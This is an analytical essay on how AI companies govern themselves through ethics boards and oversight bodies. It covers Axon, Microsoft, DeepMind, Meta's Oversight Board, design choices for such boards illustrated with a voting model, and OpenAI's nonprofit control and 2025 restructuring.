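In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. The four in favour thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The majority accepted that drones might save lives, but objected mainly because they did not trust police and courts to make the safeguards work. They argued that police forces often fail to enforce their own policies, that courts rarely hold officers accountable for abuses, and that a successful pilot would lead to sales to departments far less careful than the ones in the trial.

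Less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasoning to the company, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It was responding to the murder of 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers and suggested installing them in schools, where cameras would help a remote operator find the attacker. The board had never evaluated that use and had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board.

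Nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. Later accounts differ on the board's size, but the members' own report gives twelve, which matches the vote of eight to four. In their statement, the members who resigned complained that Axon had broken its promise to ask for their advice. They said they had always understood that the company could reject it.

Smith had already denied exploiting the shooting, telling the Associated Press that he wanted the idea to be part of the public debate on school safety (PBS, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). After the resignations he paused the project, which the members' vote had not persuaded him to do, and called the school drone "an idea, not a product" (Police Magazine). The pause held at least for a while, but by April 2023 Axon was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and that July it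 bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker.

In September 2022 Axon (2022) announced a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, under one of its vice-presidents. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain. Axon calls the council independent, but according to the company's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* it reviews only a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup found in 2023 that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website and that the new council had published none there. Axon has since posted a year-end report for 2023.

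The former members criticized company ethics boards in general as well as Axon. Ryan Calo, a law professor who had served on the board, told The Markup that commercial pressure can easily override ethics because ethics is not legally binding, so "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs of the Policing Project thought it was a mistake to rely on companies to set up such boards at all. Both had just been through a bitter dispute with Axon, but Axon does not contest the facts their argument depends on, which are that the board was advisory and that the company went ahead without it.

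Axon's later conduct on facial recognition further supports their view. In December 2025 it began a trial in Edmonton, Canada, using body cameras to check faces against a police watch list of 6,341 people and a second list of 724 people wanted on serious warrants. The roughly 50 officers who took part did not see the matches while on patrol. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025), the chief executive defends the trial as early research, argues that accuracy has improved a lot since 2019, and cites advice from the new council. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Sentinel Colorado, that Axon should publish the evaluations behind the accuracy claim. Improved technology is a good reason to reopen the question, but the public knows the new council's advice on Edmonton only through Smith's summary. The old board would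 probably have published its own assessment of the evidence.

The council is still operating. According to Police1's *Axon CEO Rick Smith urges police leaders to help shape the future* (2026), Smith told police leaders in October 2026 that the council's recommendations had not always been easy to hear. In November, Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026) described the council's input as ongoing.

### Microsoft's Aether committee

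Microsoft's ethics body, the Aether committee (short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), is part of the company rather than a separate legal entity. It advises senior leaders on the opportunities and problems that AI creates, but it can only make recommendations. Its members are the researchers and engineers at the centre of the review system that Gadinis describes.

Evidence of the committee's influence comes mostly from Microsoft. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead the committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on its advice. He did not name the customers, so outsiders can't tell how large the sales were or whether Microsoft would otherwise have made them. A more specific example is the company's refusal to put facial recognition on a Californian police agency's cameras, though Microsoft disclosed that too.

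Jessica Newman's 2020 case study for the University of California, Berkeley, attributes Aether's influence to support from top executives, regular contact with employees and experts, and close ties to the legal department. This plausibly explains why staff would take an advisory committee seriously, but it also means the committee's influence depends on management's continued support. Newman wrote before Microsoft built generative AI into most of its products, when turning down a risky use usually meant losing one customer rather than delaying a product the whole company was waiting for.

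The committee is still active in Gadinis's 2026 account, which makes it one of the longest-lived bodies of this kind. Its survival is weak evidence of success, because an internal committee that rarely obstructs management would survive just as well as one whose advice management values.

### DeepMind's boards and councils

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, was the first of these companies to have an ethics board. Its founders required one when they sold the company to Google in 2014, to guard against misuse of their technology. Google never published the board's members or rules. Press accounts describe a single meeting, which Elon Musk hosted at his rocket company SpaceX in 2015, and the board seems to have had no effect on Google afterwards. Because the board was secret, outsiders could not hold Google to whatever it had promised the founders.

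The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, relies on two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI Principles and recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model, and on what conditions. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired it. The AGI Safety Council, which co-founder Shane Legg has led, works with the first council on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, systems that match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Both were active in 2025, and Google has announced no plan to close them.

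The Responsibility and Safety Council has a more useful remit than ATEAC had, because it reviews specific models before release. But its members answer to the managers whose projects they review, and Google can rewrite the principles they apply. In February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. After that change, the council could approve projects that it would previously have had to reject.

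Researchers have concluded little about either council because Google publishes almost nothing about individual decisions. A record of how often the Responsibility and Safety Council has advised against a release, and how management responded, would be far more informative than a description of its structure.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It does not review how Meta trains or releases AI models. Researchers on AI governance study it anyway, because Meta gave outsiders much more formal power than the other companies did.

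The board's members are lawyers, academics, journalists and former officials from many countries. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, a former prime minister of Denmark, has been a co-chair. Two legal entities separate the members from Meta. Meta pays money into a purpose trust and appoints its trustees, who formally appoint the board's members. The trust funds and manages a limited liability company, which contracts with the members, so they do not work for Meta. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has already paid in.

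Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after Meta has made its decision, and Meta can also refer cases to the board. The board's rulings on content are binding, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations, not follow them (Quartz, 2026).

In September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on a Facebook video that used AI to imitate a Scottish politician's face and voice and make him appear to attack refugees. Meta had left the video up because none of its trusted partners had flagged it and it did not seem to interfere directly with an election. It had not labeled the video as AI-generated because the uploader had not disclosed this. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board found that the video was hate speech and overturned Meta's decision. Meta agreed to take it down, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In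 a second case, someone had manipulated an interview with a Muslim activist to ridicule her, and Meta's systems had automatically closed both the complaint and the appeal. The Board asked Meta to use signs of AI manipulation when deciding which complaints to examine first. Meta had to act on the rulings, but it only had to reply to this broader request within sixty days.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, count more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations by the board in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board has averaged a few dozen decisions a year for platforms with billions of users, so the direct effect of its rulings is tiny. Any large effect has to come from the recommendations, which Meta can refuse.

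Some of the Oversight Board's recommendations have changed how Meta treats users. Meta says in the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) that it now gives more specific notices to people whose posts it restricts after a government complaint. Over a year, the rate of such notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The 75% figure is harder to interpret because it counts a clearer notification the same as a change to the rules on political speech, and includes recommendations that Meta adopted only in part.

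Scholars disagree about how well Meta's Oversight Board has worked. David Wong and Luciano Floridi, the philosopher whom Google had appointed to ATEAC, reviewed its early record in 2022. They praised it for making moderation more transparent and for being willing to overrule Meta, but criticised its narrow jurisdiction and limited impact. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, is more critical, arguing that the board avoids controversial decisions, has not settled on an approach to content moderation, and measures its success badly. Her criticism comes close to a charge of ethics washing, since a body that looks like a court could give Meta legitimacy without restraining it much.

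Meta argues that the Oversight Board has real effects. In Meta's report, Turner calls the board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" and says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Yoshino and Lemos concede that the board is "far from perfect" but point to its binding rulings. The strongest form of the ethics-washing charge is wrong on this evidence, because Meta has repeatedly restored or removed posts against its own earlier judgment. Douek's worry about the larger questions is harder to dismiss. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its American fact-checking programme and rely on notes written by users, the board had no power to stop it. Later that year Meta asked the board for advice on extending the notes to other countries.

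Funding is the other weak point. The Oversight Board (2026) describes a contribution of $30 million in 2024 that secured its operations through 2027. Quartz, citing Reuters, gives the commitment as at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta agreed to fund 2028 as well, and Carozza, a co-chair of the board, welcomed the decision in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. But according to Social Media Today, Reuters reported that Meta had considered abandoning the project and that the new sum was $13 million. Only half of it had arrived at that point. An irrevocable trust protects members from losing this year's budget over a ruling that Meta dislikes. It cannot oblige Meta to fund later years, so members who want the board to last have a reason to consider how Meta will react to their rulings.

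Meta's Oversight Board has not obviously become timid so far. In October 2026 it accused Meta of "recurrent enforcement failures" around the American midterms and Brazil's presidential election (The Korea Times, *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation*, 2026). Meta apologised for temporarily removing an account belonging to the No Kings protest movement, which it blamed on automated systems, and denied favouring either candidate in Brazil. The board's remit has also grown to cover Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts. In December it announced a case about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

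### Independence, binding power and information

| Body | Independence from management | Power to bind the company | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ATEAC | Outsiders chosen by Google | None | None in practice, as it closed too soon |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Outsiders with university staff | None, but Axon promised to consult it | Products still in development, under non-disclosure agreements |
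| Microsoft's Aether | Employees | None directly; it advises executives | Internal |
| Google DeepMind's two councils | Executives and employees | Recommendations on models and safeguards | Internal, including models before release |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Outsiders, paid through a trust that Meta funds | Binding on individual posts and accounts, not on policy | Appeals, referrals and Meta's answers to questions |

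None of these bodies could have ordered the $2 billion delay in the earlier example of a model that might help criminals attack power grids. Aether or the Responsibility and Safety Council would probably hear of the weakness first, since their members work alongside the people who test models. They could recommend a delay, but executives could overrule them without anyone outside the company finding out. A body like the Oversight Board could issue a binding decision, but it would only review what the company had already done. Reviewing decisions afterward is tolerable for a post, which Meta can restore or delete later, but much less useful once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public or an attack has happened.

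Axon's board came closest to combining independence with early information. It saw ION more than a year before the public did. Its members could afford to resign because they had careers elsewhere, whereas employees who resign in protest give up their salary and often their shares. But under their non-disclosure agreements, the former members could discuss only what Axon had already made public. If Axon had kept developing the drone without announcing it, they might have resigned without being able to explain why.

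The comparison probably makes the internal bodies look better than they were. ATEAC and Axon's board failed publicly, over a staff petition and a joint letter, whereas a committee of employees can lose every important argument without the public finding out. Aether and the DeepMind councils may well have stopped dangerous projects, but the available evidence would look much the same if they had not.

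## How should an ethics board be designed?

Google and Axon had little published advice to follow when they set up their boards. In August 2019, about five months after Google closed its council, the consulting firm Accenture and Northeastern University's Ethics Institute published a white paper, *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*. The Wall Street Journal's *How to Build an AI Ethics Committee* (2019) called it a road map. The white paper sets out twenty questions for any organisation that handles data or AI, but recommends no particular design.

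Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* for the developers of the most advanced models, circulating it in 2023 and revising it for a journal in 2024. They ask how a board could reduce large-scale harm from accidents and misuse, especially threats to life, and divide the design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They criticise the white paper for covering only a handful of considerations. That seems harsh given its twenty questions, but the white paper says little about how any answer would make a model less dangerous.

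### Responsibilities

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list six tasks, and a board could take on several of them.

| Task | How it could reduce risk | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the directors on research, partnerships and fundraising | Part-time directors hear from someone other than management | Directors who care mainly about profit can ignore the advice |
| Oversee releases and publications | Members can catch a dangerous model or finding before outsiders misuse it | Needs expertise and, ideally, binding powers |
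| Help to assess particular risks | A second group may spot hazards that staff missed | Staff may check less carefully if they count on the board |
| Review risk management | Members can find procedures that look good on paper but fail in practice | Adds little where internal audit already does this, and takes a lot of time |
| Interpret ethics principles | One ruling on a vague principle can guide many later decisions | Has little effect if the principles are mainly publicity |
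| Hear from whistleblowers | Staff can report a flaw to someone they trust without leaking secrets | Easy to get wrong, and a mistake could make matters worse |

Overseeing releases is probably the board's most valuable task, because the company can still fix or withhold a model before releasing it. A board could, for example, insist that customers use a model only through the company's servers, so that the company can check who they are and cut off anyone who misuses it.

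Some of these tasks conflict. Members who helped to assess a model's risks are poor judges of whether the assessment was sound, and an engineer who thinks a release is unsafe may not confide in the board that approved it. The company also has to decide which projects must go to the board, because a board with power over releases can do little if product managers choose which ones it sees. The white paper discusses this question in more detail.

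### Legal structure

An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, that has a contract with the company. An internal board is a team or committee of employees. Only an external board can sue the company for breaking a contract, because a company cannot make an enforceable promise to one of its own departments.

This protection is limited. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier acknowledge that the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract, which usually means paying money. Suppose the contract sets a $500 million penalty for ignoring the board. In the earlier example, delaying the model would cost the company $2 billion, so it could release the model, pay the penalty and still save $1.5 billion, before counting any lawsuits over an attack. A company that wanted a firmer commitment could write the board's power into its charter or attach it to a special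 class of shares. Anthropic's trust holds such shares, but they give it power over directors, not releases.

External members also have less to fear from management, and one board could serve several companies, which would spread the cost and build experience. But few companies are likely to accept such a strong outside check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ten of the twelve developers scored zero on whether they had an oversight body outside the board of directors. These scores are consistent with that prediction, though they cover only what companies publish.

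Employees on an internal board can see more than outsiders because they know whom to ask, hear about problems informally and understand how the company really makes decisions. According to the interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), product teams at companies with established ethics teams submit documents at several checkpoints before a release, and designated people must approve each stage. The interviewees also reported difficulty influencing product decisions. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that employers' support for ethics staff was uneven. Employees on a board may also damage their careers by arguing for an expensive delay.

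A company could have both an internal and an external board. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible AI, cites the software maker SAP, which has an external advisory board and an internal ethics committee. Another way to combine the advantages of both is to let a few external members sit in on research meetings, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest. These members would learn more that way, but might also grow reluctant to oppose people they see every week.

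### Membership

The company's directors can appoint the first members or leave this to a special formation committee, as Meta did. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier generally prefer a formation committee with enough time to vet candidates, since Google's council collapsed over its membership. They want the ethics board to choose later members itself, so that the company cannot gradually fill it with allies. But a board that picks its own successors may become insular, with nobody able to correct it.

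Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct. Disagreement over a decision should never be grounds for removal. On Meta's board, members serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

Most existing boards have between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can hear more cases and include more points of view, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily, but a single conflict of interest affects it more. Most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and the white paper suggests adding specialists in the product's field and, in some cases, members of the public. Outsiders take time to become useful. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) reports that computer security researchers who discussed adding philosophers and sociologists to their conferences' ethics committees worried about unfamiliar terminology,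 gaps in technical knowledge and extra coordination.

Full-time members can study a complicated model properly, but it is hard to find experts who can give up their other jobs. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with two meetings. Members of Meta's board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. Higher pay buys more attention, but it also gives members more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

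### Decision-making

A board that votes needs rules on majorities, quorum (how many members must take part) and abstention. If the voting threshold or quorum is very high, the board may be unable to decide anything. The board also needs the right to call its own emergency meetings. If only the company can call them, it can delay discussion of a planned release until after the release.

If the ethics board's decisions are binding, the contract should specify when the company may override them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest letting the directors do so by the same majority as the ethics board's decision. For example, if two-thirds of the ethics board voted to block a release, two-thirds of the directors would have to vote to overrule it. This reassures the company that outsiders can't make the final decision, and it may not sign otherwise. But because a united board of directors can always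 overrule the ethics board, the clause protects much better against a divided or hasty board of directors than against a determined one.

A purely advisory board has to rely on pressure. It can publish its advice, its members can threaten to resign, and skilled employees may threaten to leave in support. This pressure works better if the board is free to speak publicly.

### Resources

If a company funds its ethics board directly, management can punish unwelcome decisions by cutting the budget. A trust funded years in advance, like Meta's, reduces this pressure. Philanthropists could fund the board instead, though they may have their own views on AI.

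Information is harder for the board to secure than money because the company can withhold a test result, hand it over late or bury it in a long document. Managers' reports tend to be too positive and whistleblowers' may be too negative, so Schuett, Reuel and Carlier advise members to compare several sources. They expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective.

A board can also hire its own law firm, auditors or academic testers. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier doubt that this adds much, because a company that welcomes an outside audit would commission one itself. They may be too pessimistic, because an auditor hired by the board reports to the board rather than to management, which can set a narrow scope or summarise the findings selectively when the company hires the auditor.

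### A seven-member board that can block a release

An invented example shows how much these choices could matter. Suppose a company gives a seven-member board the power to block releases, then submits a model that could help criminals attack power grids. Each independent member has a 70% chance of recognising the danger and voting to block, and the members decide separately. The table gives the chance that the board blocks the model.

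| Members | Four votes needed | Five votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent members | 87% | 65% |
| Four independent members and three company appointees who always back management | 24% | 0% |

For the fully independent board, raising the threshold from four votes to five lowers the chance of blocking by about 23 percentage points, which is the probability that exactly four members vote to block (35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³). But a higher threshold also prevents some needless delays. If the model were safe and each member had a 20% chance of wrongly voting to block it, the board would block it 3.3% of the time with a four-vote threshold and 0.5% with a five-vote threshold.

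The better threshold depends on how common dangerous models are. In the earlier example, fixing the model costs $2 billion and avoids $4 billion of expected harm, so releasing it unfixed costs society a net $2 billion. If a needless delay also costs $2 billion, the four-vote rule is better when more than about one in nine releases is dangerous.

Appointments matter even more than the threshold. If three of the seven members are appointees loyal to the company, all four independent members must agree to reach four votes, and they can never reach five. Company appointees are not always loyal. Axon chose its board's founding members, and the board still voted eight to four against the drone pilot. But a threshold equivalent to five votes in seven would have required nine of Axon's twelve members, so eight votes would not have blocked the pilot.

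Meta's Oversight Board provides realistic figures for how long decisions take. It can publish an expedited decision within 48 hours of accepting a case, but may take up to 30 days. Its target for ordinary decisions is 90 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*.

In 48 hours, the seven members could read the company's test results and question its staff, while 30 days would also let them commission their own tests. Suppose the extra time raises each member's chance of recognising a dangerous model from 50% to 70%. If the members judge independently and four votes are needed to block a model, the chance of blocking a dangerous one rises from 50% to 87%. Since a correct block is worth a net $2 billion, the longer review is worth about $750 million if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe. If each day of waiting costs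 $5 million, the extra 28 days cost $140 million. Ignoring false alarms, the longer review is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 19%.

The board should screen most releases quickly and save long reviews for suspicious ones. The contract must also specify what happens if the board doesn't decide by the deadline. If the release is then approved automatically, the company can avoid scrutiny by sending its documents late.

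The probabilities above are made up, and the assumption that members make mistakes independently is especially generous. Members who all rely on the same misleading summary will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, they all vote the same way and have a 70% chance of blocking the model under either threshold. Better information would then help far more than a different voting rule.

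### The comparison with research-ethics committees

Research-ethics committees, called institutional review boards in the United States, review studies on human subjects. Regulators began requiring them after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived men with syphilis. A committee must have at least five members, including one from outside the institution, as Isidor explains in *IRB members should be knowledgeable, diverse*.

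Research-ethics committees use a different voting rule from the one in the example above. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a majority of members must normally attend, including at least one whose main concerns are non-scientific, and a majority of those present must approve the study. If only four of seven members attend, the committee needs three votes to approve a study, so two objections would stop it. With the same attendance, a board that needs four votes to block a release could do so only if all four members objected. When a project needs approval to proceed, absence and indecision delay it instead of letting it through.

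The law also prohibits starting covered research without these committees' approval, and university officials cannot approve a study that a committee has rejected. An AI company, by contrast, can usually change or abolish its ethics board. The white paper describes a closer parallel in research on human embryonic stem cells. The US government restricted funding for this research in 2001 but did not write ethical rules for it. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, then produced guidelines that led institutions to set up oversight committees without a federal mandate. AI developers could adopt common outside standards in the same way, although, unlike universities in 2001, they are competing to sell a product.

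The comparison with research-ethics committees has other limits. These committees mostly protect identifiable people who can refuse to take part, whereas nobody can get consent from everyone a cyberattack might harm. The committees also apply fairly settled standards, while an AI ethics board has to work out what its company's principles require.

Research-ethics committees have a long history, but it does not show how well they protect people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the health department oversees about 2,300 of these committees, but that one of its agencies aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure the committees' effectiveness, according to JD Supra. It also examined the growth of two large for-profit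 review boards. Their growth is relevant to the idea of one ethics board serving several AI companies, because a board that sells its services may attract more clients if it is lenient.

### How strong is the evidence for the framework?

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier reason from general principles about incentives and from a few existing boards, mainly those of Meta, Microsoft, DeepMind, Google and Axon. They do not measure whether any design reduced harm, and they usually hedge their predictions. The white paper had even less evidence to draw on. It reports that in 2019 no data or AI ethics committee had an established record of working well.

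The boards differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one choice. Meta's board has binding powers, a trust and well-paid members, but it judges posts instead of model releases. If another company copied its structure and got better results than Axon, the cause could be the contract, the money or the easier job. The framework is therefore more reliable as a checklist of what a company must decide than as a guide to which choices work best.

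Later work has mostly added proposals and interviews. *SCOR* claims that an oversight board with outside members catches problems early and builds trust, but illustrates this with a scenario about a software company. *Minimum Viable Ethics* and the review by Deng and colleagues provide evidence about employees' working conditions that helps explain why internal boards struggle, but neither compares an external board with an internal one.

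*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) challenges reliance on a board more directly. It argues that responsibility gets lost in committees, so a named person should own each consequential decision. It also praises the rule at rocket launches that a single "no-go" from any station stops the countdown. If each member of the seven-member board above has a 20% chance of error, a single-vote rule would almost always block a dangerous model, but it would also block 79% of safe ones. The rule is therefore better suited to cases where each person checks a specific fact than to broad judgments about risk.

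Publishing who approved a release is a particular problem for ethics boards, because on a small board it also reveals who didn't. The white paper suggests keeping individual votes anonymous to protect members from retaliation, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would also keep objectors' names from the public. A company could avoid identifying objectors by publicly naming an executive as responsible for the decision and publishing only the board's overall verdict.

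Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop a system. Companies could report both without revealing how their models work. If several developers with different boards did so, researchers could start to compare board designs. However, a low number of changed decisions could mean either that the board was weak or that staff had stopped proposing things it would reject.

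## What does OpenAI show about control by a nonprofit?

Directors can overrule or close almost any ethics board. As a higher-level safeguard, OpenAI's founders gave a charity control of the whole company. In 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive and reinstated him five days later. In 2025 the charity gave up most of its direct control and received a large shareholding.

### From charity to capped-profit company

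Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The state is responsible for enforcing the mission. Delaware's attorney general describes her office as the representative of the charity's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity", in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

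In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal advocates and academics, explained how the nonprofit controlled the subsidiary in a May 2025 letter to two attorneys general. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the subsidiary. Investors had a claim on profits but no vote on who was in charge. The nonprofit's directors therefore governed the business as well as the charity, and they owed their duty to the charity's mission. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which put the mission first, bound every investor and employee.

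The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also announced that only a minority of its directors could hold financial stakes in the subsidiary, and that those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Because the charity's directors controlled the whole business, the attorneys general could supervise almost everything OpenAI did.

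### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three were executives: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with safety, security or finances.

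Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. Investors pressed for Altman's return and considered suing the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take the jobs at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

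The directors agreed to Altman's return late on 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new directors. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

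The former directors explained their reasons only later. In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other, and that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He thought the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

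Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. By his account, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible in law, because a charity whose purpose is that AGI should benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a particular business. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, also commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project.

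### Which of the board's powers worked?

In Fried and Reiter's terms, the board was a mission guardian, a self-appointed body that could override investors. It had about as much legal authority as such a body can have, and no court reversed the dismissal.

| Power on paper in November 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The board could dismiss the chief executive | It did so, then reversed the decision within five days |
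| The board could put the mission ahead of investors' returns | Investors considered suing, but the staff's threat settled the matter first |
| The board could manage the for-profit company | Most of the staff threatened to leave |
| Directors could choose their own successors | They used this to bargain, and kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it for about four months |
| The nonprofit could keep AGI outside Microsoft's licence | Nobody tested this before OpenAI gave it up in 2025 |
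| Attorneys general could enforce the charity's purpose | They did not intervene publicly in 2023, but used this power in 2024 and 2025 to negotiate over the restructuring |

The nonprofit board's powers worked when they required only a vote or a signature. But managing the company also required several hundred skilled people to keep working for it, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. It already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so a team that moved there could have continued much of its work.

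The episode leaves open whether a charity can overrule a popular chief executive, because with only one case it is hard to know how much of the failure came from the structure and how much from the way these four directors used it. They published no evidence, had no permanent successor ready and did not prepare their largest partner. A board that had documented its reasons and explained them to staff on the first day might have kept enough staff to stand by its decision. But the pending share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back whatever the evidence.

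### The conversion of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority, because the nonprofit held charitable assets in his state. In May 2025, after talks with both offices and public criticism, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

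The conversion took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, a stake valued at $130 billion (KPBS, 2025). Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the earlier structure and the first proposal.

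| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full management of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, can remove them, and has approval rights over safety and security |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Right to govern AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
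| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

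The most unusual term is in the company's charter, which requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in matters of safety and security. For those decisions, this rule replaces the usual PBC balancing duty. In the earlier power-grid example, the directors could not count the $2 billion cost of delay as a loss to shareholders, though they could presumably still argue that the revenue would serve the mission.

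OpenAI also agreed to:

- have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, although the board itself judges who is independent;
- publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which goes beyond the PBC statute;
- put at least one director besides the safety committee's chair on the Foundation's board only, within a year;
- train directors who sit on both boards in their different duties each year;
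- give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its Class N rights.

A San Francisco court would hear disputes over the California agreement, which ends only if both sides consent. The agreement gives the attorney general early warning of changes, access to executives, and experts paid for by the Foundation. He cannot veto most changes under the agreement, so if he objects to one, he must rely on his existing authority over charities.

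### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not to the PBC's. It oversees how the company handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives it what the California agreement calls an "effective approval right" over actions in this area.

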